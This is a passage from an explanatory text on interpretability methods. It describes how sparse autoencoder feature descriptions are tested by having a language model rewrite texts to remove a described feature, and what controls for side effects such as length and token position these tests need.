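| Peer reviews | Retrained model and SAEs | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.14 |

The target changed more than the other features in every case, so the descriptions helped Gemini find what to edit. The difference was clearest for well-described features in peer reviews, where the target changed about five to nine times as much as the others. In one of the detectors for general text, the target and the other features changed by almost the same amount.

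These figures don't translate directly into rates of removal. They are absolute changes, so a rewrite that strengthened the feature would count as much as one that weakened it. A change of 1.0 means complete removal only if the feature started at its mean strength. If it started at twice that, a drop of 1.0 would leave half of the activation.

### What the detector's score adds

Setting feature j to zero inside the detector lowers the score by wⱼ · hⱼ. A rewrite of the text that removed only this feature would lower the score by the same amount. If an actual rewrite has a different effect, it removed the feature incompletely or changed other features that the detector uses.

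Across features, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.36 to 0.62 for general text and 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews. In one peer-review detector, Dugan and colleagues divided 124 features into four groups by description score. The correlation rose from 0.78 in the lowest group to 0.87 in the highest. They conclude that Gemini could remove better-described features more precisely, but each group had only 20 to 44 features, so the increase could be due to chance.

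The two effects can differ greatly even when their rank correlation is high, as they do for some of the most frequently targeted features.

| Description (shortened) | Text | Score change when set to zero | Score change after rewriting | Change in target | Change in other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "paper" in academic reviews | Peer reviews | +0.22 | +0.23 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Commas within sentences | Peer reviews | +0.16 | +0.18 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
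| The word "is" | Peer reviews | +0.30 | +0.91 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Forms of "to be", such as "is" and "are" | Peer reviews | +0.03 | +0.54 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Periods and apostrophes | General | −0.37 | +0.12 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The edit for "paper" worked almost perfectly. The edit for "is" also changed its target a lot, but the score moved three times as far as expected. One can replace "paper" with "study", but removing every "is" requires rewriting many sentences.

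The edit for periods and apostrophes barely changed its target feature and altered other features instead. This isn't evidence against the description, because hardly any text can do without periods. The detector also uses the maximum activation over the document, so removing nine out of ten periods might not lower it at all. Dugan and colleagues attribute the weaker results for general text to common punctuation features like this one.

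Even a perfect edit can have side effects. One peer-review detector has two features that are both described in terms of the word "potential". Setting each to zero separately lowers the detector's score by an average of 0.52 and 0.31, respectively. Removing the word from a document that activates both should lower the score by about 0.82, roughly 60% more than setting only the first feature to zero.

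Different features often share a description. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 human-annotated features in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M and found that the average annotation applied to 3.07 features. An edit can therefore confirm that a description fits a feature without showing how that feature differs from others with the same description.

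Like other removal tests, this one can't show when a description is too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". A description that mentioned only "Tom" would be too broad, but removing "Tom" would still turn the feature off.

In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' real activations. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. To fix this, they suggest better hard negatives and synthetic data. For this feature, a generator could write "Goodbye Tom", which should activate it if the description is right.

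### Controls for side effects

Even a careful rewrite changes more than one property. In the dog example, "It sat by the door" has one word fewer, so every later token moves to an earlier position. "Poodle" may be two tokens, while "dog" is one. Such details can matter, since Tian and colleagues found that generated texts failed more often when the trigger came early.

Researchers usually edit passages chosen because the feature fires on them, so almost any change is more likely to lower the activation than to raise it. In the TopK SAEs that Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied, paraphrasing alone turned off most of the features closest to the cutoff. A drop in activation after removing a property is therefore weak evidence that the feature responds to that property, unless other edits of the same size have less effect.

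Suppose a researcher takes 20 activating passages for each of two features, makes three edited versions of each passage, and finds these average activations. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 |
| Property removed | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated property changed | 9 | 3 |
| Paraphrase that keeps the property | 8 | 2 |

Removing the property lowers both features' activations by 9. An unrelated change lowers feature A's activation by only 1, so most of its drop comes from the property. For feature B, an unrelated change lowers the activation by 7, so at most a small part of the drop is specific to the property. Without the last two rows, the two explanations would look equally good.

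For the sentence about the marathons, an unrelated edit could change "ten" to "nine". A suitable paraphrase depends on the explanation. If the explanation is the expression "under someone's belt", the paraphrase has to keep that expression, as in "With ten marathons already under her belt, she felt ready." If the explanation is about having experience, "She had already run ten marathons" should also activate the feature. If only the first paraphrase activates it, the wording matters and the broader explanation is wrong.

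To control for length and position, the researcher can replace a word instead of deleting it, choose a replacement with the same number of tokens, and keep the edit close to the token where the feature fires. Adding the same neutral sentence before both texts in a pair shows whether the result depends on where the texts start.

Measuring other features helps find changes that a reader would overlook. If removing "belt" also turns off a feature for sport, the rewrite has probably changed the subject. An average over all other features can hide such a change. With 100 other features, an average change of 0.14 could mean that all of them changed slightly, or that 14 changed by their full mean activation and the rest not at all. Researchers should look at the largest changes individually.

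Dugan and colleagues rewrote each document up to 50 times, targeting a different feature each time. Comparing a feature's activation in the rewrite that targets it with its activation in the others would show whether it responds to its own description or to rewriting in general. A researcher could also give the generator descriptions of randomly chosen features, as Li, Wu and colleagues did in their test of coverage. If removing what a random description names lowers the feature's activation just as much, the real description hasn't passed the test.
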